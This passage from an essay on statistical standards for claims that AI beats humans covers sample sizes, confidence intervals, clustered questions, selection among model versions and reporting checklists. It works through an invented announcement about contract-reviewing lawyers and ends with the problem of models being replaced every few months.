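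| It is better than these people under these conditions | Low end of the 95% interval above 50% | About 49 games if it wins 70%, or 196 if it wins 60% | Named people, with details of how the organisers chose and paid them | A fresh test, if someone picked the system from many |
| It is better than the best people | Low end of the 95% interval above 50% against the top players | At least as many games, spread over all of them | A list of top players fixed beforehand, with time to study the AI | A second match, preferably with different organisers |

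A program with a 20% chance of winning each game would win two in a row only 4% of the time, so two wins can rule out a gross weakness. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol supports the second claim and none of the stronger ones. NooK's result against eight bridge champions supports the fourth claim, but only for card play. The 60 straight wins by Master, AlphaGo's successor, come closest to supporting the fifth.

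Some of these numbers are conventions, including the 95% confidence level and the 80% power. A 99% confidence level would require 292 games instead of 196. The 20% floor and the 5-point margin are also choices, and organisers should change them to suit the decision. A hospital might reject a diagnostic system that is 2 points worse than its doctors, while a games company might not mind a 10-point gap. Oh describes the 60% threshold as a lenient choice and cites other researchers who recommend 75%. The 50% line is not a choice, because being better means scoring above 50%.

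"Better than the best people" can mean better than their average or better than each one of them, and the second takes far more games to show. Suppose an AI wins 70% of its games against every player in the world's top ten. About 50 games in total, five against each player, would usually show that it is better than the ten on average. To show that it is better than each of them, the AI has to pass a separate test against each player. With 49 games per player, it would pass any one test 80% of the time but all ten only 11% of the time. An 80% chance of passing all ten would take about 99 games per player, or nearly 1,000 in total.

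Organisers can invite everyone on a fixed list of players, but test questions are nearly always a sample. In February 2026, NIST's *New Report* described pairs of models that differed significantly on the questions in a test, but whose differences were no longer significant when the analysis allowed for the choice of questions. A company could therefore truthfully say that its model beat people on one test without having evidence that it would beat them on the next test.

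### What the report should contain

A reader can check which of the five claims a result supports if the report includes:

1. The number of independent games or questions. If they come in groups that share an opening, a passage or a judge, the report should give the number of groups.
2. The margin and its confidence interval, calculated from paired differences if both sides faced the same questions.
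3. The number of entrants, and the number of systems, versions and prompts the developer tried, including private ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who adjust a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.
4. The stopping rule, any margin for equality, and the result that would have counted against the claim. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends registering the plan in advance. None of the three company reports that Reed and colleagues checked said what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.
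5. How the organisers found, chose and paid the people, and how many dropped out.
6. The exact model version, the date and the settings. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full texts said whether it was on.
7. The conditions for each side, including time, tools, information, number of attempts and whether the people could use AI.

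A small study can report most of this well. *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (2026) compared human analyses of papers with those from an AI system called Gauntlet. Evaluators preferred Gauntlet's analysis for 15 of 20 papers and the human analysis for four, with one tie. Excluding the tie, the Wilson interval for Gauntlet's win rate is 57% to 91%.

Some judges scored several papers, so the researchers calculated intervals by judge and repeated the tests with each judge counted once. Gauntlet's lead in total score held in every version of the analysis, but they also reported that its lead in one category, critical rigor, did not hold when they averaged the scores by judge. Twenty comparisons were enough here because the lead in total score was large.

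### An invented announcement

Suppose a company announces that its AI outperforms expert lawyers at reviewing contracts. The AI answered 84% of 200 questions correctly, and the lawyers answered 78% correctly.

The model was right and the lawyers wrong on 24 questions, and the reverse was true on 12. If the 200 questions are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the model's 6-percentage-point lead runs from 0.2 to 11.8 points, so the lead is barely statistically significant.

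But the questions came from ten contracts, with 20 questions on each, and a different lawyer reviewed each contract. A weak lawyer or an odd contract affects all 20 questions. If the differences within a contract have a correlation of 0.05, the 200 questions give about as much information as 103 independent ones. With only ten contracts, the multiplier for a 95% interval also rises from 1.96 to 2.26. The interval now runs from about −3 to 15 points, so the lead is no longer significant.

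The company had also tried 12 versions of the model on the same questions and reported the best. If the versions were equally good and luck typically moved each score by 2 points, the best would score about 3 points too high. That leaves an estimated lead of about 3 points, with an interval from roughly −7 to 12.

The company had planned to test five lawyers and added five more when the first result was not significant. Checking twice raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%. This matters less here because the final interval includes zero.

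The "expert lawyers" were unpaid volunteers in their first year of practice. Each had 30 minutes and no reference materials, while the model could search a legal database. The test therefore included no experts, and the database may explain some or all of the model's lead.

At most, these data support the claim that "the best of 12 versions of our model, with a legal database, outscored ten unpaid first-year lawyers without one, 84% to 78%, on questions about ten contracts." If the company had defined "grossly worse" beforehand as a 10-point deficit, it could add that its model is not grossly worse than such lawyers under those conditions.

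To support a stronger claim, the company should choose one version and test it on new contracts. For 80% power, it would need about 37 lawyers, each with a different contract, if the true lead is 6 points, or about 150 if the lead is 3 points. To claim anything about experts, it would have to recruit experts and give them and the AI the same database.

Oh suggests milder wording for leaderboard results, such as "ranks first on this benchmark", but concedes that people may still read this as a claim of general superiority, so Oh recommends giving the win rate and the size of the lead alongside it. The claim in the lawyers' example should also appear with these figures, because many readers will see only the headline.

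### Models that change every few months

The main objection to these standards is that meeting them takes too long. AI companies release new models every few weeks or months, while an academic paper can take a year. By the time researchers have recruited 150 lawyers and published the results, the company that made the model may have replaced it twice.

Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far each tested model was behind the best available model on an index of AI capability. The median paper's lag was 10.45 points at the time of testing, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was growing by about 4 points a year. It was only 3.52 points in the papers that stated their test dates, so part of the 10.45-point figure may come from guessing the dates of the others.

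An old result is still useful if it favours the AI. If last year's model beat the lawyers, this year's probably would too, although companies sometimes make a model worse at one task while improving it at others. A loss by last year's model is only weak evidence about this year's, so delays tend to make the published record understate what AI can do.

Most items on the list take almost no time to report, because the company already knows which version it tested, how many versions it tried and what it paid people. A claim that includes a version and a date also stays true after the company replaces the model.

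Human scores are slow to collect, but researchers can often reuse them. If the questions stay private, researchers can test each new model on them within hours, without retesting people. McCaslin and colleagues note that human scores change slowly compared with those of AI models. Reuse works badly for forecasting, where new questions keep replacing the old ones. Reuse also brings back the selection problem if a company tests many versions of a model on the same questions and reports the best result.

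Researchers can also pool results across versions. NIST analysed 22 language models on three tests together, using a statistical model that estimated each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. This often gave narrower intervals than analysing each language model separately, but it required more assumptions about the data.

Researchers can also fit a trend to successive versions. The evaluator METR does something like this with the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Romero and colleagues cite its 2025 estimate that this length was doubling every seven months.

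Using earlier versions' results to estimate the newest version's performance adds limited precision. Suppose four versions each take a test of the same size. Averaging their results halves the standard error, but the average understates the newest version's performance if the versions are improving. Fitting a straight line allows for steady improvement, but it reduces the standard error for the newest version by only 16%. With ten versions the reduction is 41%, but the trend may not be straight over that many versions. NIST still lists how to measure improvement over time as an open question.

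Sequential tests deal with the delay more directly because they can stop early. Even with a fixed number of games, about a dozen are enough to confirm the lead of an AI that wins 90% of the time. A narrow lead can still take hundreds of games to confirm, even with a sequential test.

The objection is therefore strongest for narrow leads. If a model's lead would take a year to confirm and the company will replace the model in three months, the full test is probably not worth running. The company can still report the score with its interval and say that the model won this event.
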